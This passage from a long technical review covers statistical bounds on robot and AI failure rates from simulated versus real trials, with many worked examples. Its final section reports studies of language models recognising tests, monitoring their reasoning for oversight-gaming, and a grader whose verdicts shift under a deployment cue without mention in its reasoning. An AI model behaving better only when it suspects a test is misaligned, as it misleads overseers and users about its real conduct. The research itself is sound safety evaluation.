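| 2 | 71% | 70% | 0% |
| 3 | 61% | 60% | 10% |
| 4 | 48% | 50% | 30% |

The ranking is reversed, but ten runs per cell are weak evidence of that. If variants 1 and 4 were equally good in reality, variant 4 would still get all three successes about one time in ten. The drop in the success rate is clear, because a controller that really succeeded 80% of the time would fail every run in only about one of ten million sets of ten runs.

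The scanned copy also helps identify which assumption failed. Each variant did about as well in the copy as in the 20 simulated homes, so the drop can't be explained by unrepresentative conditions, such as this home being unusually hard. It must come from the simulation not reproducing the real home faithfully. Gervet and colleagues trace the drop to differences between simulated and real images. An object recogniser they trained on simulated images scored 0.45 on simulated images and 0.10 on real ones. The modular controller was less affected because its learned component receives only a map, which looks much the same in simulation and reality.

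A bound computed from simulation would have held for the modular controller. The controller failed in 19% of simulated runs, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 21%, and in 6 of 60 real runs, or 10%. But it failed for different reasons in the two settings. Five of the six real failures came from the depth sensor, which mirrors and television screens can confuse. The simulated sensor made no errors. More than half of the simulated failures came from objects that the scanning process had made unrecognisable, and most of the rest came from flaws in the scanned floor plans that left passages too narrow. Neither problem occurred in the real homes.

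The bound therefore held because the simulator's extra hazards caused more failures than the hazard it left out would have. A more realistic simulator could give a false bound. If better scans removed both kinds of simulated failure and the robot then succeeded in those runs, the simulated failure rate would fall to about 3%, while the real rate would stay near 10%.

### Robot arms

Robots that handle objects are harder to simulate, because the result depends on friction, weight and contact. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, built a set of simulated scenes called SIMPLER for two common robot arms. They aimed for a simulator that ranks controllers correctly, not one that reproduces real success rates, and they did not claim a bound.

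They measure ranking errors with *mean maximum rank violation*. For each controller, they find the others that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and take the largest difference in real success rate between it and any of those. They then average these differences over all controllers. Suppose three controllers have real success rates of 90%, 85% and 40%. If the simulator swaps the first two, the score is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0)/3, or about 0.03. If it swaps the last two, the score is (0 + 0.45 + 0.45)/3, or 0.30. Ordinary rank correlation would be the same in both cases.

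The table gives their results for two tasks on one of the arms. For the real-world figures, each controller made 75 attempts to pick up a can and, with one exception, 54 attempts to open or close a drawer.

| Controller | Can: real success | Can: simulated | Drawer: real success | Drawer: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1, fully trained | 85% | 86% | 87% | 73% |
| RT-1, after 15% of training | 92% | 71% | 80% | 57% |
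| RT-1-X | 76% | 57% | 63% | 60% |
| RT-2-X | 91% | 79% | 48% | 25% |
| Octo-Base | 29% | 17% | 33% | 23% |
| RT-1, start of training | 13% | 3% | 0% | 14% |

When the task was picking up a can, the simulator ranked the three best controllers in the reverse of their real order. The rank violation is still only 0.03 because their real success rates lie within 7 percentage points of each other, a difference that 75 attempts can't reliably detect. The ranking transferred in the sense that the simulator separated good controllers from poor ones, but the success rates often didn't transfer. For example, the partly trained RT-1 failed to pick up the can in 8% of real attempts and 29% of simulated ones.

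Across six controllers and three tasks, the simulated success rate was below the real one in 14 of 18 cases, so an upper limit on failures based on simulation would usually have held. The worst exception was the barely trained RT-1, which succeeded in 14% of attempts on the simulated drawers. Operators stopped testing it on real drawers after two attempts because they thought it might damage the robot. The simulator recorded only whether the drawer moved, so its results would not have shown such damage.

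Li and colleagues also show that a simulator can predict how sensitive a controller is to a particular change. Patterned tabletops lowered two controllers' success rates by 25 percentage points in reality and 24 in simulation, while plain coloured ones lowered them by 4 and 2 points. In simulation, Octo-Base failed every attempt when the robot arm had its original colouring but succeeded 29% of the time with one retouched version, while RT-1-X was less sensitive to the arm's appearance. The researchers therefore predicted that changing the real arm's appearance would affect Octo-Base more. When they wrapped the arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's performance did fall more than RT-1-X's.

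They got these results only after tuning the simulated joints to follow recorded movements, pasting photographs of the real background behind the scene, and copying real textures onto the objects. On the drawer task, the visual corrections together reduced the average difference between simulated and real success rates from 27 points to 14. Plausible changes to friction and weight moved success rates by up to 15 points but left the ranking mostly unchanged. With that much uncertainty in α, the excess of real failures over simulated ones, the simulated runs can't support a bound of 0.1%.

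A good ranking on one set of tasks doesn't guarantee a good ranking on another. *AutoEval* (2025) presents a system that automatically tests robot arms in the real world, and compares its results with those of human-run tests. The system's results matched the human-run tests better than SIMPLER's simulated results did, both on a sink scene from the original SIMPLER set and on a new drawer scene. The study also included a cloth task, but SIMPLER's underlying software couldn't simulate soft objects, so that task had no simulated score. Gaps like this make simulated tests unrepresentative, because they leave out the tasks that are hardest to simulate.

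The 2026 benchmarks still focus on ranking. *SimFoundry* (2026), which generates simulated scenes automatically, reports rank violation as well as the correlation of scores, because a high correlation doesn't show that the order is right. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) notes that correlation is also unstable when the controllers have similar real success rates. Developers most need help choosing between such controllers.

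A constant error affects neither the correlation nor the rank violation. If every controller's success rate is 30 percentage points lower in reality than in simulation, the correlation is 1 and the rank violation is 0, yet every bound from the simulator could be false. Pooling tasks can also make a simulator look better than it is. *H2RBench* (2026), which tests how well robots learn from recordings of people, computes its correlations over 16 combinations of method and task. Pooling gives a steadier estimate, but if some tasks are easy both in simulation and in reality and others are hard in both, the pooled correlation will be high even when the simulated results don't distinguish the methods on any one task. The benchmark therefore also reports rank violations within each task. Even a correlation of 0.9 over 16 independent points would have a 95% interval from about 0.73 to 0.97.

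### Bounds checked on hardware

Two groups published a statistical guarantee together with runs on a physical robot. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) first measured the gap between their simulator and reality. The simulator was a very simple model of a vehicle that can drive and turn. They sent a real robot to a random place, gave it a random command, and measured the distance between its predicted and actual positions after one step. They repeated this N times and used the largest distance as their allowance for the gap.

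At most a share ε of further measurements will exceed that allowance, with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N. This is the rule of three again, except that a measurement larger than any seen so far counts as a failure. For wheeled robots at the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech, N was 600, so the allowance should cover at least 99.5% of steps with 95% confidence. For a four-legged robot, N was 100, so the allowance should cover at least 97% of steps with the same confidence. The researchers checked the claim for the wheeled robots against a total of 2,400 measurements, and it held.

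They then added a random disturbance, up to the size of the allowance, to every simulated step and looked for a controller that could handle it. After 300 simulated runs, they had 95% confidence that each chosen controller's failure rate was at most 1%. They had tried at least ten sets of controllers for each robot, and choosing among them without a statistical correction could have made this bound too low. To guard against that, they simulated the final controllers in 20,000 random scenarios, and the bound still held.

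Finally, they ran the controllers on the real robots, with random obstacle layouts. All 40 runs at the Robotarium and all 10 with the four-legged robot succeeded. These results are consistent with the 1% bound, but there were far too few runs to confirm it. With 95% confidence, 40 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 7%, and 10 show only that it is below 26%.

The two guarantees together also don't guarantee that the real robot is safe. The allowance covers a single step, and a run could last 200 steps. If 99.5% of steps fall within the allowance and steps are independent, only 37% of 200-step runs stay within it throughout. The simulated disturbance varied at random from step to step, so it tended to cancel out. A real robot that always drifts to the left would build up a much larger error from deviations of the same size. The measurements also used random commands,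 which may not resemble those the controller gives near an obstacle. Akella and colleagues write only that a controller that is safe in their simulator "should likely" be safe on hardware, which fairly describes what they proved.

The allowance also depends on the environment. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022), an earlier study from the same line of work, measured the gap for a four-legged robot. The measurements were repeatable but differed between environments, so a developer would have to repeat them for each new kind of floor.

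### When the robot's actions change what it sees

A robot's own movements determine which views its camera gets, so a correction to its vision can invalidate the data behind that correction. Suppose a robot drives around some rooms while its software draws boxes around the chairs, and the developer finds that boxes 10 cm larger would have covered the chairs in 95% of cases. With the larger boxes, the robot keeps further away and takes other routes. It now sees the chairs from new angles, where the software may be less accurate, and 10 cm may no longer be enough. The test conditions were representative until the developer applied the result. (The groups of machines in the previous section had the same difficulty with their safety margins.)

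*Perceive With Confidence* (2024) solves this by making the calibration independent of the robot's route. For each calibration room, the method finds the smallest enlargement that makes the boxes cover the chairs from every position in a fixed sample, which gives one number per room. Conformal prediction turns the numbers from about 400 rooms into an enlargement that is sufficient in, say, 90% of new rooms. The paper uses a slightly stricter threshold than the ordinary formula gives, so that the guarantee holds with 99% confidence for the particular rooms in the calibration set. If the planner never enters space the boxes might occupy, the same guarantee limits collisions to at most 10% of new rooms.

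The researchers compared this with a calibration that averages over positions instead of using the worst one. In 100 new simulated rooms, the worst-case version kept the rate of missed obstacles below every limit they set, while the averaged version exceeded all of them. The two versions differed only in how they treated the robot's position, so this result directly shows that the shift matters. The researchers then tested a four-legged robot in 30 real arrangements of four to eight chairs, and report that the experiments support the guarantee. Even with no collisions, 30 trials could show only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

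The guarantee in *Perceive With Confidence* holds only if the obstacles stand still, the robot knows its own position, and new rooms come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms, which can be real rooms or simulated copies of real ones. It limits the percentage of rooms in which the robot is unsafe, not the percentage of runs. With a limit of 10%, a robot could be safe in nine homes out of ten and hit an obstacle on every run in the tenth.

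A bound can also carry over to the real world and still be useless. In *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, a workshop paper from August 2026, Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues studied a search-and-rescue robot's vision software, using rendered images of a disaster arena and photographs of a physical version of the same arena. One program, which classified patches of ground into four types, was almost as accurate on the photographs (58%) as on the rendered images (60%). Standard conformal prediction, calibrated on the rendered images, still achieved the guaranteed coverage on the photographs, but only because it returned all four types every time. An adaptive variant gave smaller sets, but it needs a supply of correctly labelled real images because it adjusts its threshold whenever the true answer falls outside the set.

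A second program, which outlines objects and types of ground, was scored only on the pixels it labelled, which made up 6% of the rendered images and 1% of the photographs. Its accuracy rose from 54% on the rendered images to 98.5% on the photographs, where its stated confidence also matched its accuracy much better. A robot needs to know about the other 99% as well, so this is a failure of the outcome measure.

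Argüello Ron and colleagues also show how treating dependent trials as independent can mislead. The first program's confidence matched its accuracy slightly less well on the photographs. This difference looked statistically clear when they treated 11,413 patches as independent, but the patches came from only 72 photographs. When they resampled whole photographs instead, the interval for the difference became about three times as wide and included zero.

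### Cars on test tracks

Testing full-size cars both in simulation and in the real world takes much more time and labor. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested a Lincoln sedan running Apollo, an open-source driving program, at a test site in California and in a detailed simulated copy of the same streets. At the site, eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes.

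The researchers studied a single scenario, in which the car turns right while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. In the simulator, they varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2% were unsafe, meaning the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. The researchers then took seven cases to the track, where a motorised dummy played the pedestrian, and ran each several times.

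| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 cases) | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Safe (5 cases) | 15 | 1 | 14 |

The simulator was good at finding dangerous situations. Five of the eight runs it predicted to be unsafe were unsafe, and in one of them the car repeatedly inched forward and hit the dummy. This makes the simulator useful for choosing which tests to run on a track, which was the purpose of the study.

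A bound depends on the second row, because the simulated failure rate is too low if cases that pass in simulation are unsafe in reality. One of the 15 runs that passed in simulation was unsafe in reality, and with so few runs the true share could be as high as 28% at 95% confidence. In simulation, 98% of cases were safe. If one in 15 of those were unsafe in reality, along with five in eight of the other 2%, the real failure rate would be nearly 8% instead of 2%. That figure only illustrates the arithmetic, because the researchers deliberately included cases close to the boundary and did not draw them at random.

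In the one miss, the simulated car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian. On the track, the distance was 1.94 metres in one run and about 6 metres in the other two. A single simulated result can't represent that spread. Part of the variation arose because a person started the dummy by hand at the end of a countdown. Fremont and colleagues therefore simulated four of the track runs again with the recorded timings. At the worst point, the simulated paths still differed from the real ones by 5 to 11 metres or seconds, compared with roughly 1 to 4 between repeated simulations. They conclude that their simulator is not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car. The assumption that the simulated environment matches the real one failed, and they suggest causes such as a slight slope in the road and differences in the sensor data.

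Small cars allow many more runs. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used a one-sixteenth-scale model car on an 11-metre track, and simulated copies of both, to test three neural networks that steer by camera. After checking that each network could drive 50 laps without leaving the road, they disturbed the camera images and ran 642 single laps, half of them simulated. They trained one version of each network on simulated images for the simulated car and another on real images for the model car, so some of the difference between the simulated and real results may come from the training data.

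In 570 of the laps, the disturbance was an ordinary kind of image damage, such as blur, fog or a change in brightness. The three networks together left the road in 197 of 285 simulated laps and 206 of 285 real ones, so the rate seems to transfer almost perfectly, at 69% and 72%. The average conceals large differences that go in opposite directions:

| Image damage | Laps in each setting | Stayed on the road in simulation | Stayed on the road in reality |
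|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
| Weather | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Brightness and contrast | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Reduced resolution | 45 | 30 | 35 |

If changing light were the model car's main problem in use, the simulator would predict success in 40% of laps, but the real figure is 16%. Failures were also more serious in reality, where cars left the road without recovering in 191 laps, compared with 152 in simulation. The overall rates agreed only for this mix of disturbances, so a bound that had seemed well supported could fail under a different mix in use.

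The other 72 laps used adversarial images, in which an attacker adds a faint pattern that makes the network steer the wrong way. The attack forced the car off the road in 32 of 36 simulated laps but only 22 of 36 real ones, so the simulator overestimated the risk. One network withstood every attack on the real track. Stocco and colleagues suggest that the noise in real images disrupts the pattern. The three networks ranked in the same order in both settings, for image damage and for attacks, but with only three networks that could easily be luck.

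In their measurements of undisturbed driving, the simulated and real cars' steering commands were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars' positions on the road differed significantly. The real cars drove less smoothly, perhaps because motors and wheels take time to respond. Testing a component is therefore not enough, because a guarantee about the steering network's output could have held on the real cars even if one about the car's path failed.

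Of the tests that the simulated car passes, Stocco and colleagues propose repeating on the real track only those in which the network's uncertainty was higher than usual, and they find that this can halve the number of real runs. This is a sensible way to look for failures, but it could make a bound on the failure rate unreliable. The same study found that the networks' uncertainty differed between the simulator and the track, so a test with low uncertainty in simulation may not be safe to skip. To estimate a failure rate, a developer would also have to run a random sample of the skipped tests on the track, since any failures among them would otherwise go uncounted.

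## Correcting simulated results with a small number of real trials

A developer who runs a random sample of situations both in simulation and in reality can measure the simulator's average error and subtract it from the average result of thousands of other simulated runs. The corrected figure describes the real system even if the simulator is poor. The share of real trials this saves depends on how well the simulator predicts which real trials will fail, and in published experiments it ranges from zero to more than 80%. The robust bound described earlier also allows for the simulator's error, but it requires the developer to assume the size of that error.

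### The calculation

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the correction for scientists who have many machine-made predictions and few measurements. They note that survey statisticians already had a version for averages, the "difference estimator". In robotics, simulated runs take the place of the predictions and real trials take the place of the measurements. The developer:

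1. runs the system in many simulated situations and averages the results;
2. picks a few situations at random, runs each of them in reality as well, and averages the real result minus the simulated one;
3. adds the two averages.

Suppose a robot arm succeeds in 92% of 2,000 simulated runs, and the developer also carries out 60 paired trials:

| | Real success | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 44 | 10 |
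| Simulated failure | 1 | 5 |

The arm succeeds in 54 of the 60 simulated trials (90%) and 45 of the 60 real ones (75%), so the real success rate is 15 percentage points lower. The corrected estimate is 92 − 15 = 77%.

The margin of error has two parts. The difference is −1 in ten pairs, +1 in one pair and 0 in the other 49, which gives a variance of 0.161. The variance of the 2,000 simulated results is 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.074. The approximate 95% margin is

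1.96 × √(0.161/60 + 0.074/2000) = 0.102

or about 10 points. The 60 real trials alone give 75%, with a margin of about 11 points. The 2,000 simulated runs therefore help about as much as nine more real trials would. They add so little because the correlation between simulated and real results is only 0.45. More simulation wouldn't help either, since nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 60 pairs. Even with unlimited simulated runs, the margin would only fall from 10.2 to 10.1 points.

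The corrected estimate is right on average however poor the simulator is, because the simulator's error is added in the simulated average and subtracted in the difference. If a broken simulator reports a success every time, the corrected estimate is 100% + (75% − 100%) = 75%, with the same 11-point margin as the real trials alone. If the simulated results in the example kept their success rates but had no correlation with the real ones, the margin would grow to about 13 points, and the developer would do better to use the real trials alone.

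### What the developer still has to assume

The correction measures the simulator's error instead of assuming a faithful environment, but the other six assumptions remain. Both the paired situations and the extra simulated ones have to come from the deployment distribution. If the developer avoids real trials that might damage the robot, the pairs may miss the situations where the simulator is most misleading. The system also has to stay the same, because an update can change both the simulator's error and the failure rate.

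The simulator has to stay the same too. Angelopoulos and colleagues require that the predictions don't depend on the data used to correct them. A developer who adjusts the simulator until it agrees with the 60 real trials therefore needs new pairs to measure the remaining error.

The formula with 1.96 is a large-sample approximation, and it is very inaccurate when failures are rare. Suppose a robot never fails in simulation but fails in 1% of real runs. There is a 55% chance that 60 paired trials include no real failure. In that case every difference is zero, and the formula gives a failure rate of exactly 0% with no margin of error. A safety claim needs intervals that are valid for samples of any size, which Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe.

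### SureSim

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction, under the name SureSim, to a Franka Panda robot arm, using intervals that are valid in small samples. The arm had to pick up an object and put it on a plate or in a box. The researchers collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. For the extra simulated runs, they used more than 2,100 other object models from a public library.

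The researchers tested two controllers. The first, a diffusion policy, generates movements much as an image generator produces pictures. It had learned from 200 demonstrations with a tomato, so most of the test objects were new to it. The second was π0, a general-purpose robot model that they had fine-tuned on seven objects. Each run received a score from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp.

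Every test used 60 paired trials and 90% confidence. For the diffusion policy, each trial was the average score for one object over five starting positions, so 60 trials required 300 runs of the real arm.

| Test | Correlation | Average real score | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.72 | 0.246 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
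| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.825 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.983 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

For the diffusion policy, 700 extra simulated trials reduced the interval's width from 0.187 to 0.16. The differences between real and simulated scores have about half the variance of the real scores, which would halve the number of real trials needed if nothing else affected the width. The actual reduction is smaller, probably in part because an interval that is valid in small samples has to allow for the full range of possible values, and a difference can lie anywhere from −1 to 1.

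The third test was the same as the second but left out the hardest starting position. That position was hard in both simulation and reality, so the simulator had helped predict the low scores there in the second test. At the three easier positions, π0 nearly always succeeded, and the simulator couldn't predict the few failures. This is discouraging for safety claims, because developers want low failure bounds for systems that rarely fail.

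Adding simulated trials stopped helping fairly soon. Badithela and colleagues tested π0 at four positions and drew repeatedly from their object library to produce up to 50,000 extra simulated trials. The interval from their main method stopped narrowing within the first 5,000, at a width set by the 60 pairs. Narrowing it further requires more pairs or a better simulator. Predicting single trials more accurately is hard, partly because a real arm can succeed once and fail the next time from the same starting position. The researchers reduced this problem by matching the random seeds and averaging simulated runs over 20 slightly different positions for each real trial.

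Their results also show how much depends on representative conditions. In the test with four positions, π0's average simulated score was 0.820 on the paired objects but 0.772 on the library objects. The corrected estimate is therefore about 0.78, nearly 5 points below the average real score. If the library objects are harder, the estimate applies to the library, not to the 120 real objects, and it is right only if the simulator's error is the same for both. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that they could only approximately meet the assumption that both sets come from one distribution, because there is no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models.

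The experiments on the real arm measured how wide the intervals were, but couldn't show whether they contained the arm's true average score, since nobody knows that score exactly. To check this, the researchers compared two versions of the simulator with different lighting, treating one as reality, and also ran SureSim on artificial data with a known average. On the artificial data, its intervals contained the true average at least as often as guaranteed.

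### Control variates

The basic correction uses the simulator at full strength whether or not it predicts well. An older method, *control variates*, multiplies the simulator's contribution by a weight β:

estimate = real average + β × (average of extra simulated runs − average of paired simulated runs)

Setting β = 1 gives the basic correction, and setting β = 0 ignores the simulator. In the example with 60 pairs, the best weight is about 0.63. The estimate becomes 75 + 0.63 × (92 − 90) ≈ 76%, and the margin falls slightly, to 9.8 points.

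With unlimited simulation and the best weight on the simulated results, the share of real trials saved is the square of the correlation between simulated and real results. A correlation of 0.9 saves 81% of them, 0.5 saves 25%, and 0.1 saves 1%. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses this correlation to plan how many real measurements a study needs.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, tried control variates on driving logs. They rebuilt recorded drives in a simulator and compared how close the car came to other vehicles in the real and simulated versions. They had 138 pairs from intersections and another 781 simulated events. The correlation between the real and simulated results was 0.995, and the variance of the estimate fell by 83%. Reaching the same precision with real events alone would have required 807 of them. The correlation is probably so high because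 the simulator starts from a recording of the drive it reproduces.

In their test on a four-legged robot, by contrast, the simulated runs helped little. The robot had to move at a commanded speed, and its errors in simulation had a correlation of only 0.07 with its errors in reality. With 200 pairs and 400 extra simulated runs, the variance fell by 0.3%. The researchers then used 50 of the pairs to train a small model that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but those 50 pairs could no longer be used for the estimate, so the variance fell by only about 6%.

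#### When the intervals are too narrow

A developer usually has to estimate the best weight from the same few pairs used to compute the interval, which is a mild form of uncorrected selection. In *PPI++*, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) proposed a version of prediction-powered inference that sets the weight from the data, and wrote that its intervals "always improve" on those from real data alone. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show that this is true only for large samples. For normally distributed data, the method improves on real data alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), or 0.13 for 60 pairs. Below that, errors in the weight reduce precision more than the simulator improves it.

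Mani and colleagues also find that choosing the weight on the same pairs used for the estimate biases the estimate and tends to make the interval too narrow. The developer can avoid the bias by choosing the weight on one half of the pairs, applying it to the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the two results. With 60 pairs, splitting them this way raises the required correlation to 0.19.

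The intervals in *Sim2Val* have a related weakness. One version relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution but requires the true variance, and the developer has only an estimate. Badithela and colleagues tested this version on artificial data with 100 pairs. Its intervals remained valid at 99% confidence, but at some other levels they missed the true average more often than they should have, and the problem worsened with more simulated data. A developer with real data can't tell whether the intervals miss too often, because that would require knowing the true average.

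Luo and colleagues also note that driving logs often over-represent interesting or dangerous scenes, so they may not match the deployment distribution. They add that their method estimates average performance, and a good average can hide rare, severe failures.

### Real trials without simulated twins

A real trial can't always be paired with a simulated twin, for example when nobody measured exactly where the objects stood. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, replaces the twin with a model that predicts the outcome from a description of the situation, such as a photograph of the starting scene. The model can be trained on data from simulations, older versions of the system or other countries. The estimate uses only real outcomes and unlabelled situations from the deployment distribution, so bad training data make it less precise but don't bias it.

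One test of the method used a real robot arm that stacks blocks. The prediction model learned from 5,000 simulated runs of a different controller and from the real trials. With 100 real trials and 200 photographs of other starting positions, the method consistently reduced the variance. In another test, using American driving data to help estimate a planner's average error on German clips reduced the variance by 15–20%, which narrows the interval by about 8–11%. The largest reduction in variance, 38.4%, came from a test on successive versions of a driving system, in which a more detailed simulation stood in for reality. The intervals are again large-sample approximations.

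The method in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) remains fully valid in small samples because it takes evidence only from real trials. For each possible success rate, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets on every real trial, at odds that would be fair if that rate were true. In a fair game, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The developer rules out each rate at which the gambler reaches $20, and the remaining rates form a 95% interval. Simulation results affect only how much the gambler stakes. Misleading results lead to worse bets, which widen the interval, but the 95% guarantee still holds. It also holds if the developer checks the interval after every trial and stops at any point, a practice that would invalidate most ordinary intervals.

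Across synthetic data and tests of three robots, the betting intervals were on average 52% narrower than those from the other methods, or 32% narrower with at most 30 real trials. The comparison leaves out SureSim, which needs paired real and simulated trials and so applied to only one of the tasks. In two of the robot tests, Chen and Weng had no matching simulator and used made-up probability distributions instead. Those distributions contain no information about the robot, so much of the gain in those two tests must come from better staking.

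#### Rare failures

Each success multiplies the gambler's money by at most 1/0.999. Even with perfect advice, the gambler therefore needs about 3,000 successes in a row to rule out a failure rate of 0.1%, the same number the rule of three gives.

A small number of paired trials also can't rule out rare failures. If simulated and real outcomes match in all 60 pairs, failures that occur only in reality could still affect up to about 5% of situations, at 95% confidence. The correction reduces the number of real trials needed when failures are common enough to appear in the pairs and the simulator reproduces them.

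### Simulation-gap functions

Akella and colleagues used a single fixed allowance for the gap between a robot and its simulator. A *simulation-gap function* sets a separate allowance for each robot state and command, so a controller can leave a larger margin where the simulator is less accurate. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) extends the idea to systems with random noise.

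Despite the title, their experiments use only simulations. For TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, they measure the gap between a few simple equations of motion and Gazebo, a detailed physics simulator that stands in for the real robot. A second experiment, with a pendulum, uses another simulator in the same way.

Their earlier method assumed that Gazebo always responds identically to the same command. Gazebo's random noise caused a controller designed with that method to hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 runs from one starting position. The new method averages 1,000 noisy responses for each sampled state and command. Its controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs, which gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.3% on its collision rate in Gazebo from that position.

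The published guarantee, stated as 95.95%, is that the robot's average path avoids the obstacles and reaches the target. Individual runs can be unsafe even when the average path is safe. If half the runs hit the left wall of a corridor and half hit the right, the average path goes straight down the middle. The guarantee also applies to a physical robot only if the Gazebo simulator closely matches reality, which Sangeerth and colleagues assume. They leave measuring the gap with real data to future work.

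### How common paired trials are

Other researchers have begun to use the paired correction. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which evaluates robots on delicate handling tasks, combines paired trials with simulated scenes rebuilt from images of real ones. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) presents SureSim as a way to get a valid interval for real performance.

Many simulators could benefit from the correction. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents that control robots by writing code, describes a video-generating model that Google's robotics team used as a simulator. For the team's strongest controller, the model's predictions across different kinds of unfamiliar conditions correlated with real performance at 0.86 but underestimated the controller's success rate. Paired trials can correct such a consistent underestimate. However, most results for code-writing robot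 agents come from simulation alone, and the survey recommends that every report state how many paired trials it includes, if any.

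## Language models that behave differently when they recognise a test

Paired trials can correct a simulator's errors because the robot runs the same controller in both settings and doesn't detect which one it is in. A language model may be able to recognise a test, and if it behaves better when it does, its test results will overstate how well it behaves for users. There is good evidence that current models can recognise most conventional tests. The evidence that recognition changes their behaviour is weaker and mixed.

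### Why more trials don't help

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in a share a of conversations when it believes it is being tested, and in a share b when it doesn't. It recognises a share t of test conversations as tests, and mistakes a share u of real conversations for tests. Then

failure rate in tests = t × a + (1 − t) × b

failure rate in use = u × a + (1 − u) × b

and subtracting the first line from the second gives

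use − test = (t − u) × (b − a)

This difference is the α of the earlier sections, the excess of real failures over simulated ones. If a is 0.01%, b is 1%, t is 99% and u is 5%, the chatbot fails in 0.02% of tests and 0.95% of real conversations. A developer who runs 3,000 tests has a 55% chance of seeing no failures and announcing a bound of 0.1%. A million tests would lower the bound to about 0.022%, even further from the real rate. Published safety scores also estimate only how a model behaves in tests. For example, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that a model from the company Reflection refused 88.9% of harmful requests.

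In the formula, a equals b for a model that recognises every test but behaves the same way regardless, so its bound is unaffected. If the model behaves worse when it suspects a test, perhaps because it thinks nobody real can get hurt, the test overstates the danger.

A developer who knew which tests the chatbot had failed to recognise could reweight the results, as with a covariate shift. Each unrecognised test would get a weight of 0.95/0.01 = 95, and each recognised one a weight of about 0.05. Nearly the whole estimate would then depend on about 30 of the 3,000 conversations, which would give a bound of only about 10% even if all 30 were clean. Getting 3,000 unrecognised tests would take about 300,000 tests. The developer would also need a reliable way to tell which tests the chatbot had recognised.

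### Measuring recognition

The most direct way to check whether a model can recognise a test is to show it a transcript and ask whether it comes from one. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, did this with 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given a random test transcript and a random real one, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans and 50% for guessing. Both the model and humans did better on transcripts of agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, than on ordinary chats.

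In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) applied three measures to GPT-5.2. The first was a detector like Needham and colleagues'. The second was a monitor for statements in the model's reasoning that it is in an alignment test, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend. The third was a monitor for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade the work.

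| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector, asked directly | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% of alignment tests, none found in capability tests | 0.018% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 61.9–76.0% of alignment tests, as low as 0.84% in other tests | 0.12% |

The detector's judgments depended largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Its mistakes on real conversations mostly involved users who were trying out the model or asking for help with homework. The detector was a separate copy of GPT-5.2 that read the finished transcript and answered a question about it. Its results therefore show that the model can recognise a test when asked, but not that it does so unprompted while working on a task.

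Stated reasoning is closer to what the model considers during the task, but it can leave out things that influence the answer. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with models that grade other models' answers. The researchers added one sentence to the grader's instructions about what would follow from its scores. When the sentence said that high scores would lead to deployment, DeepSeek-R1-32B marked 23.3% of a set of borderline answers as unsafe, down from 33.1%. A keyword search of the reasoning for 4,560 judgments found no mention of these consequences. The experiment did not study whether models recognise a test, but it shows that a cue can change a model's output without appearing in its stated reasoning.

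Metagaming is a broader category than recognising a test. A model, like an employee, can consider how a reviewer will judge its code without suspecting a test. The metagaming score also depends on how a second model interprets the first model's reasoning.

The three measures give very different values of t for the same model. With a and b as before, the detector's figures imply a failure rate of 0.02% in tests and 0.95% in use, so the tests understate the failure rate in use almost fiftyfold. The highest figure for stated awareness implies a much smaller error, with rates of 0.73% in tests and 1.0% in use. A developer can't choose between these corrections without knowing which kind of recognition affects the model's behaviour.

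### Does recognition change conduct?

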